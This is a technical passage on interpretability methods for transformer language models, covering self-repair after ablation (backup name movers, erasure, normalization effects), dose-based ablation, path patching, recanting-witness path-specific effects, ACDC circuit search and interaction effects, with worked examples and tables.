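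At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs subtracting less, not from other attention layers taking over. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that either mechanism can make the total effect zero. Suppose a component contributes u to the output, and a later component either erases that contribution or serves as a backup for it:

| Later component | Its contribution before removal | Its contribution after removal | Output before | Output after |
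|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | u | u | u |

In both cases the direct effect of the removal is −u, the total effect is zero and the compensation is u. But in the intact model the eraser already cancels the first component's contribution, so removing that component loses nothing that the model was using. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking what the later component contributes before the removal.

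Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. McGrath and colleagues tested this explanation on the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout but still showed compensation. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

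### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on general text. They used a million tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data, for the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer tokens for larger models such as Llama-7B. Since a head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged compensation over the 2 percent of tokens where that effect was largest. In every model family, many heads in later layers showed compensation.

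The effects of ablating single heads varied greatly from token to token, although researchers had hoped that these smaller ablations would give cleaner results than McGrath and colleagues had obtained with layers. In Pythia-410M, ablating a single head might lower the logit by the head's full direct effect on one token, hardly change it on another and raise it on a third. Head 20.14 in that model had substantial direct effects, but they showed no clear relationship with the change in logit after ablation. A compensation figure such as 70 percent may describe the middle layers of one model on factual prompts, but it is not a reliable correction for the measured effect of a particular head on a particular token.

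On average, the compensation was incomplete. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, because components differ so much in importance that even a large reduction in a component's measured effect will often not change whether a researcher includes it in a circuit. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components, especially if some of them receive much more compensation than others.

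### Compensation without a backup

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed compensation, even though no attention or MLP layer comes after them. (In this model, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer work in parallel.) Only the final normalization can cause this compensation. If removing a head reduces the divisor from s to s′, every remaining contribution grows by a factor of s / s′, as the formula in the previous section shows.

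Rushing and Nanda checked how often this happens for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99 percent when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They explain that a head strongly promoting the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the stream, and an unrelated output is unlikely to restore the length.

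Zero-ablating a head that had been promoting the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but recommends treating this only as a sign that the mechanism matters. The average was meaningless without limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent. With that limit, the same average could arise if normalization outweighed the direct effect on 30 percent of tokens and did little on the rest. The figure is a share of the direct effect, although the paper's discussion describes it as a share of the compensation. If compensation offsets 60 percent of a head's direct effect, normalization at this rate would account for half of that compensation.

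Erasure explains another part of the compensation. Head 10.11 in Pythia-160M comes just before the final MLP layer. Rushing and Nanda selected the tokens on which this MLP layer compensated most for the head's removal and found the neuron that responded most strongly on each. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the head was removed, even though the MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. They call this response *anti-erasure*. As with the erasing heads in GELU-4L, no component takes over the removed head's function.

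A few neurons produced much of this response. In Llama-7B, the strongest of 11,008 neurons compensated for at least a tenth of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But which neurons responded most varied with the prompt. After head 10.11 was removed from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in a layer also made small changes that largely canceled out, so the combined compensation from the strongest responders can exceed the layer's net compensation.

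### Finding the backup name movers

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-documented case of heads that contribute more after other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues discovered them by ablating the name movers together, noticing how little the logit difference fell, and measuring the remaining heads' direct effects again.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal, setting the three name movers' outputs to zero. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or by 11 percent. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly. The row for MLPs and embeddings below is what remains after subtracting the heads' contributions from the total, and the last digits do not always add up because of rounding:

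| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| MLPs and embeddings | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a compensation of −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24. The eight backup heads supplied half of it, and the remaining heads, which include the two negative name movers, supplied the other half.

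These figures show that compensation took place, but finding the responsible heads in a less familiar circuit requires a search. Since single ablations tend to miss backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers:

growth score = size of the head's effect after the removal − size of its effect before

Both are total effects. The "size" is the variance of the changes in all the logits, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities, so the method does not require the right answer. Subtracting the effect in the intact model prevents heads that were already important from outranking the backup heads.

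They tested the score by ranking the 141 other heads and checking where the eight documented backups appeared. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
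| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth score | 0.941 |

The list still needs checking by hand. Its top eight heads included four of the backups, and its top twenty about six.

The result depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that resembled the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Rescaling does not explain the result either, since freezing the normalization raised the AUC to 0.983.

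Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads produce the compensation by removing the name movers and freezing the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing these heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with large variation between random sets. The selected heads' responses therefore help to maintain the answer.

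However, a large loss from freezing does not show that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing the eight heads that AtP\* ranked highest caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Gong and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the logit difference. This gave an AUC of 0.971, which is unsurprising because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in a similar way. But the top eight heads repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7, and freezing them caused a loss of 1.62. A frozen negative name mover keeps subtracting as much from the logit difference as it did before the removal, so freezing it causes a loss even though it is not a backup.

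There is less evidence that the growth score works elsewhere. Gong and colleagues removed various groups of heads from GPT-2 small and compared the scores with how much freezing each remaining head hurt performance. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they first removed the four main induction heads. In every model, then removing ten more heads with high growth scores did more damage than removing ten random ones. Averaged over model families, however, AtP\* did slightly better than the growth score, even though it uses no information about the removal.

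### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that the low scores in the intact model are not just a matter of poor estimates. Some backups are impossible to find there by examining one component at a time. The proof constructs an example, which becomes the following if the name movers are worth 3 units of logit difference:

logit difference = 3q + 3(1 − q)b

Here q is 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are gone, and b is the activation of a backup, which is 1 unless it is ablated. The model also has an irrelevant component, with an activation of 1, that does not appear in the formula.

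When q is 1, the second term is zero and the logit difference is 3 for any value of b. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is 3(1 − q) = 0. The irrelevant component has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three quantities gives the two components the same value. When q is 0, the logit difference is 3b, so ablating the backup reduces it by 3, while ablating the irrelevant component doesn't change it. The growth score distinguishes the two components because it uses measurements from both states.

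The proof shows that such a backup could exist, not that trained networks contain one. The documented backups are not completely dormant, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact model. The proof also covers only information about each component by itself. Gong and colleagues identified the backups in the intact model with an AUC of 0.93 by measuring how closely each head's output size varied with the name movers' output sizes. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the indirect object's name gave an AUC of 0.96, so someone who knows what to look for can find these backups without removing anything.

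The backup heads may not be specific to the IOI task. Rushing and Nanda report that they also copy names on ordinary text. Feeding them the residual stream that the name movers read makes them copy names in the IOI task too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. Under this explanation, removing that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job. This can't be true of all heads, since other heads do not seem to compensate when previous-token and induction heads are removed.

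### Ablation as a dose

Removing a component completely compares only two states, so it doesn't show what happens between them. In the two made-up examples of heads A and B, B was 2 − 0.5A in one and max(0, 1.5 − A) in the other. B contributes more in both examples once A is gone, but in the first it rises steadily as A shrinks, while in the second it stays at zero until A falls below 1.5.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured the states in between. Their models had to judge whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. Suppose a component has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Its midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and its contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the component to any value v then gives a dose

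λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the component has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is processing, and at λ = −1 it has the activation it would have on the other statement.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2.5. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 2.5 / (−3) = −1.67, which goes further than swapping in the partner's value. On the false statement it gives +1.67, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. Setting the neuron to 2.5 gives a dose of zero on both. The usual mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average, but not on every pair, because the formula divides by the contrast. When Ahmad and colleagues placed mean ablation of the name movers on this scale, the dose for head 9.6 fell outside the range from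 −1 to 1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs.

In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the correct judgment. They changed the dose of these "core" neurons and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the right answer. These parts were single neurons or other fixed directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. To measure a direction's contribution, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded the drop in the right answer's lead. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line, which they call an affine law:

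contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how the direction's contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with negative γ a *counterweight*, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and one with positive γ a *relay*. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for networks in general, because the search covered only directions with recognizable output words.

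A neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. Its fitted line is roughly −1.78 − 1.16λ:

| Dose of the core | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −2.94 |
| 0 (no signal) | −1.78 |
| −1 (swapped) | −0.62 |

The neuron works against the right answer at all three doses, but less so when there is less signal to oppose. Removing the core's signal therefore improves the neuron's contribution by 1.16, which would count as compensation in an ablation study even though the contribution is still negative.

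Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the contributions at ½ and −½, depending on the model. This is evidence against sharp thresholds in the directions where the lines fit, but the response may not be exactly straight, since a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new ones better. The responses level off outside the range from −1 to 1.

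The network's weights give some indication of the coupling before any intervention. The better a direction's input weights align with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This alignment does not predict the slope's sign. The alignment also correlates about as strongly with the direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may not be specific to compensation.

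### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation comes from releasing a coupling that existed before the ablation, not from recruiting a dormant component. They tested this on the IOI circuit by varying the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, using pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. The intervention could affect ten of the circuit's heads, all in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. These included four documented backups (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) and the negative name mover 10.7, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. This fits the table above, in which heads other than the backups supplied half of the compensation.

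The count of seven depends partly on how one measures a head's contribution. With the reference values used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes. With the values used for the main result, heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded, and the other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response. That response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, which suggests that much of the core's influence on 11.10 passes through 10.7.

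Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant components that the removal activates, but their measurements show a gradual response. When they scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent. These averages show no sign of a threshold. Both papers also find that ablating a component in the intact model can be a poor guide to its importance.

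Their disagreement is partly about wording. If B = 2 − 0.5A, one can say that B adds more when A is missing or that B always subtracts half of A, and both descriptions give the same output for every value of A. "Counterweight" is the more natural description of head 10.7 and the Qwen neuron, because they work against the right answer in the intact model. It is less natural for the backup name movers, which as a group already support the right answer. Their negative slopes mean only that they would support it more if the name movers' signal were weaker.

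Even a fully dormant backup could have a standing coupling. In the example from Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup's effect is 3(1 − q), which is zero in the intact model, where q is 1. If q could fall gradually to 0, the effect would rise linearly, so the backup would count as a counterweight. A backup with a threshold, such as max(0, 1.5 − A) when A is 2, would be a real counterexample, because a slight change in A would not affect it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that finding such a component anywhere would refute their account, and that their results do not rule one out.

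The papers conflict over head 10.6. Gong and colleagues set three name movers to zero and found that the head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope, but they changed only two of the name movers, leaving 10.0 working, and measured a total effect, which later heads can offset. These differences might explain the conflicting results.

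The growth score is more relevant for someone who intends to remove a set of heads, since it identifies the heads that the model will then depend on. These can include heads that cannot respond to the removal, such as backups 9.0 and 9.7, which Ahmad and colleagues had to leave out. However, a score based on complete removal cannot show the shape of the response, and zero ablation may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

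The dose experiment shows the shape within the range of normal activations, and whether a component was already opposing the answer. It needs matched pairs of prompts and a signal with two opposite values, and it covers only the components the researcher chose to measure. These requirements also limit its use in explaining the variation that Rushing and Nanda found. Ahmad and colleagues suggest such variation arises because a randomly chosen replacement gives a different dose each time. This is plausible, but ordinary text has no matched partner from which to calculate a dose, and they tested the law only on true-or-false judgments and the IOI task.

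## Measuring the effect along one path

In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads have a large total effect on the answer and almost no direct effect. These two numbers suggest that the heads work through later components, but not which ones. To find the connections, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which changes what one component sends to another while the rest of the network receives the original output. Barez and colleagues write the effect of the connection from component i to component j as

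effect of i → j = M(normal run) − M(run with the connection i → j patched)

M is the metric, such as the logit difference. The normal run's value comes first in the subtraction, so a positive effect means the connection supports the answer.

### Four runs of the model

The *sender* is the head whose output changes, and the *receiver* is the place where the change arrives. The receiver can be the query, key or value of one or more later heads, or it can be the final residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

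1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean output. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would compute from this altered stream.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, with the sender back to normal. Overwrite only the receiver's query, key or value with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and read the logit difference.

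Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had three unrelated names in place of the original ones.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open because Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs and layer normalization. Their "direct" paths can therefore pass through several MLPs, but not through another attention head.

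This makes their direct effect different from the strict one. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later MLP responds to that output by subtracting 0.5. If the final stream is the receiver, path patching that removes the head's contribution lowers the logit difference by 1.5. With the MLP frozen as well, the drop would be 2.

If the receiver is another head, the restriction applies only before the receiver. All components after the receiver, including any backup heads, respond in the fourth run. The measured effect is therefore direct up to the receiver and total from there on.

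### From the S-inhibition heads to the name movers

Wang and colleagues first used the final stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that influence the name movers. They focused on the name movers' queries at the last word, because the values seemed only to copy the names, and the keys at "Mary" probably held little information about the task, since "Mary" comes early in the prompt. With these queries as receivers, patching four senders significantly reduced the logit difference. These were heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four connections together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which explains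 the drop.

Path patching established the connection but not what passes along it. For that, Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary patching of the four heads' outputs. The experiment with swapped names changed both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, so they also changed each separately. The logit differences were:

| Information about the name | Original position | Inverted position |
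|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while inverting the name lowers it by 1.8 to 2.2. The S-inhibition heads' output therefore mostly conveys where the first "John" is, and to a lesser extent which name to avoid. These are total effects, so they include the four heads' effects through other paths.

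Repeating path patching with the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers identified duplicate-token and induction heads. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 also appeared to influence the answer through the S-inhibition heads' *keys*, but in the opposite direction. As with the birth control pill, the total effect would show only the net of these opposing effects.

### Testing whether a set of paths is enough

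Wang and colleagues patched one connection at a time and looked for a drop. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, instead started from a hypothesis that certain paths from the input to the output are enough to produce a behavior. They then corrupted all the other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

To corrupt one path without disturbing another, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

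output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Numbering the copies gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this step *treeify*, because copying every shared part turns the graph into a tree. Each copy can now take its value from either the clean or the corrupted prompt.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12. If f₁ did not use f₀'s output, setting x₃ to 0 would leave this unchanged. The output falls to 4, so f₁ does use f₀'s output.

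Since few hypotheses about real networks hold exactly, the method scores them:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the other paths corrupted) / (average change with all paths corrupted)

In the example, this is 1 − 8/12, or 33 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute changes so that opposite errors do not cancel.

They applied the test to the standard account of induction heads, which continue a text of the form "A B … A" with "B". In this account, a previous-token head marks B as following A, and the induction head then finds B by that mark and copies it. The model was a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They studied two induction heads in its second layer, and defined zero on the scale as the result of corrupting every path through these two heads:

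| Paths in the hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also the same tokens' routes through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also routes that match up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also routes for copying words that tend to recur | 73.5% |

The last addition came from examining the text on which the reduced model did worst. Besides performing induction, one of the two heads seemed to promote any earlier word of a kind that often recurs, such as a name.

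A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100 percent by definition, so a gain in score has to be weighed against the number of paths added. Here, only a few paths were added and they had a plausible interpretation, but the final hypothesis still left about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

In a second experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They ranked the heads by their individual effects and added them to the hypothesis in that order, while keeping all the MLPs. Two heads, 8.8 and 9.1, gave a score of 72.8 percent, and eight of the 144 heads raised it to 98.0 percent.

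The corrupted prompts also contained numbers, so this result covers only heads that depend on *which* number the prompt contains. It does not cover heads such as 5.6 and 6.1, which may help to recognize that a number is present. Corrupting their input with random noise lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1 percent to 82.5 and 83.9 percent, respectively, while replacing the number with a different one left it almost unchanged.

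The score also doesn't show that the other 136 heads do nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that determine an output by majority vote. Any majority of them would receive a perfect score, although the rest also contribute to the vote.

### The recanting witness

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that their patched output matches what Pearl calls a *path-specific effect*. This is the effect a cause has along chosen paths while the other paths carry what they would have carried without the change. Some of these effects are impossible to measure in studies of people.

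Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain why, using the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In their simplified model, AZT affects survival directly and can also cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival and leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which also affect survival. Headaches matter only because patients take painkillers for them.

Suppose researchers want to measure the effect of AZT on survival while holding antibiotic use at what it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly, which they want to include, and through antibiotic use, which they want to exclude. So they must give pneumonia the value it would have with AZT when it affects survival directly, and the value it would have without AZT when it determines antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness* because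 it takes different values on different routes, like a witness who changes their story.

The two stories concern the same patient, and no trial can observe both. The following example adapts their proof. Two populations each consist of three equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | Population 1: pneumonia without AZT | Population 1: with AZT | Population 2: without AZT | Population 2: with AZT |
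|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | No | No |

In both populations, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT, so a trial gives the same result in each. Suppose doctors prescribe antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia. The effect in question depends on how many patients would have pneumonia with AZT but would not receive antibiotics without AZT. These patients make up two thirds of the first population and one third of the second. Trial results could not distinguish the populations even if pneumonia or antibiotics were also assigned at random.

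The same question can be answered for painkillers. Headaches influence survival only through painkillers, so headaches need to take only one value, the one they would have without AZT.

Cross-world independence, the assumption that makes natural direct effects measurable in people, does not remove the obstacle because it concerns two different variables. A recanting witness requires knowing how two states of the same variable are related in one person. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats the separate effects of two routes through a shared witness as unmeasurable without stronger assumptions, although data can determine their combined effect. Avin and colleagues note that one such assumption, that the whole system is linear, makes the separate effects measurable.

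In a network, researchers can store both states of a component and send a different one along each path. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) calls this an *edge intervention*, in which a variable takes one value for one connection and another value for the next. The residual stream makes such interventions easy because each attention head reads a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one term in one head's input and leave it unchanged everywhere else.

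Path patching always relies on this ability. If the prompt is the cause, the sender is a recanting witness, because the receiver gets its corrupted output while every other component gets its clean output. If the sender is the cause, any MLP between it and the receiver can be a recanting witness. In the third run, which determines what the receiver gets, that MLP responds to the altered sender, but in the fourth run it has its clean value.

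### Dependence without a direct connection

Some researchers use the name "path patching" for a procedure that freezes nothing. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied heads in five models that work through chains of facts and rules. They replaced one head's output with its corrupted value, let the whole network respond, and recorded the new output of a later head. They then inserted only that later head's output into another clean run. The score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts that this closes:

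score = (clean logit difference − patched logit difference) / (clean logit difference − corrupted logit difference)

Nguyen and colleagues call this *total-effect path patching*. Suppose head A influences head B, and B influences head C, but C reads nothing that A writes. Changing A changes B and therefore C, so the pair A and C can get a high score. Wang and colleagues' procedure freezes B, so C does not change and the effect of A on C is zero.

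A high score therefore shows that C depends on A, but not that the dependence is direct. Nguyen and colleagues say this explicitly and describe the connections in their diagrams as causal dependencies. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they draw an arrow from head 2 in layer 10, which reads the condition of a rule, to head 23 in layer 14, which helps match conditions to known facts, but other heads or MLPs may lie between them. The scores for different arrows also can't be added up, because A's influence on C through B counts toward both the score from A to C and the score from B to C.

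Nguyen and colleagues caution that the score favors pairs with a strong receiver, because the receiver's own influence on the output limits the score. The original procedure also favors these pairs, since it too measures the effect at the output. To compare how strongly several senders affect one weak receiver, a researcher could measure the change in the receiver instead.

The total-effect version is suitable for predicting how a later head in the working model would respond if someone altered an earlier one, but not for mapping the direct connections between heads.

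### Searching all the connections

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The earlier head in each pair can affect the later one's query, key or value, which makes 28,512 possible connections before counting MLPs, embeddings and the output. Wang and colleagues avoided testing them all by working backward and testing only connections into receivers they had already found to matter.

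Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with the complete network and goes through the components from the output back to the input. At each component, it corrupts the incoming connections one at a time and measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If corrupting a connection increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search. The connections left uncorrupted at the end form the circuit.

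Conmy and colleagues treat MLPs as separate components, so a connection between two heads excludes routes through MLPs. This makes it more direct than a path as Wang and colleagues define it.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had described.

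The algorithm was less reliable on two tiny transformers built to carry out known programs. It performed poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the result changed with the order in which it tested the connections.

Redundancy can cause this. Suppose either of two connections is enough for the right answer. Corrupting the first one tested doesn't change the answer, so ACDC removes it. Corrupting the second then makes the answer wrong, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works, but the order of testing determines which connection it includes, and the other looks irrelevant.

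The search is also slow. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 processor to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. Researchers have tried three ways to speed up the search.

The fastest method estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which took less than ten seconds in the same comparison. These estimates often differ from the measured effects. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they explained only about 27 percent of the variance in patching results on one task, yet recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. The paper attributes this to the fact that choosing a circuit depends more on ranking the connections correctly than on estimating the size of each effect accurately.

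A second approach, *edge pruning*, learns which connections to keep by gradient descent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many connections and the same performance, and that it works on a 13-billion-parameter model. However, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that it requires changes to the model's architecture and additional memory.

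The third keeps path patching but searches fewer heads. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first discard heads using a score that takes little compute and is based on the heads' weights and activations. One version of the score uses the difference between a head's activations on clean and corrupted prompts, which helps keep heads that matter only for the task. Because some important heads behave similarly on both prompts, the researchers combine the score's selection of heads with that of a standard pruning method. This removed 56 percent of the heads on average, and path patching on the rest took 60 to 93 percent less time than on the full model.

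The accelerated search can miss heads, because path patching cannot find a head that the first step has discarded. Across four models and five tasks, it recovered an average of 64 percent of the heads that ordinary path patching had selected. Its circuits preserved 70 percent of the models' performance, compared with 76 percent for ordinary path patching. Some of the missing heads may have been redundant, but a researcher who needs a complete list should not rely on the accelerated search.

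### What other paths and later responses add

A sender with a small effect along one path may still be important, because it may affect the output along another path. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room and asked which object would be in view. They patched each head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the others frozen and measured the effect on the output. The heads with large effects were mainly in layers 21 to 28, and early heads had almost no effect.

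This fits Yang and colleagues' view that the later layers select the answer, and disabling the chosen heads did reduce accuracy. But direct effects tend to be larger for late components whatever the task. Yang and colleagues also found that information about the viewer's orientation builds up in the first 20 layers, so heads there could be essential too.

Adding up the effects of separate paths does not solve the problem if the paths merge in a nonlinear component. In the example with four copies of the input, corrupting x₃ alone lowers the output by 8, and corrupting x₂ alone lowers it by 5. Corrupting both lowers it by 9, not 13. Both paths pass through f₁, which squares the sum of their values. This gives 3² = 9, while squaring the values separately would give 2² + 1² = 5. The difference of 4 is an interaction effect.

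MLPs create such remainders throughout a transformer. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) split each MLP's output into a part for each input and a "compensation" term for what is left over. "Compensation" here means an arithmetic correction, not a response to damage. They argue that path patching misses dependencies along a whole chain of components because it alters only one component or connection. This criticism fits Wang and colleagues' procedure better than Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', which can corrupt a complete path from input to output. Adding the compensation term makes the sum exact, but it does not determine how much of the remainder to credit to each path.

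Path patching also leaves out any compensation by heads between the sender and the receiver. Receivers patched as a group also cannot respond fully to one another. When Wang and colleagues patched the queries of all three name movers, head 10.0 kept its recorded query even though heads 9.6 and 9.9, one layer earlier, had changed their outputs. They used ordinary patching for the experiments on names and positions because, in some groups of heads, the effect of earlier heads on later ones is too large to ignore.

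## Measuring interaction between components

Interaction effects arise between single components as well as between paths, and they can make noising and denoising give different results for the same head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate these effects from ordinary patching runs. In GPT-2 small, the head with the largest denoising effect on the IOI task ranks only twelfth by noising because of interaction.

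### Four runs

The prompt is the cause here, and a component is the mediator. Whatever reaches the later layers without passing through the component is its *bypass*. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream that enters the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. The component and its bypass can each carry clean or corrupted values, which makes four runs:

| | Component corrupted | Component clean |
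|---|---|---|
| Bypass corrupted | Y₀₀: the corrupted prompt, unpatched | Y₀₁: denoising |
| Bypass clean | Y₁₀: noising | Y₁₁: the clean prompt, unpatched |

Denoising compares the two runs in the top row, which differ only in the component:

pure indirect effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

Noising makes the same change to the component, but with a clean bypass:

noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

The interaction is the difference between the two:

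interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀)

The noising effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any network and any pair of prompts. If the interaction is positive, the component's clean value helps more when the rest of the network is also processing the clean prompt, and if it is negative, the clean value helps less.

For head 9.9, the main name mover, Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. The pure indirect effect was 2.575 and the interaction was −2.281, so the noising effect was

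2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

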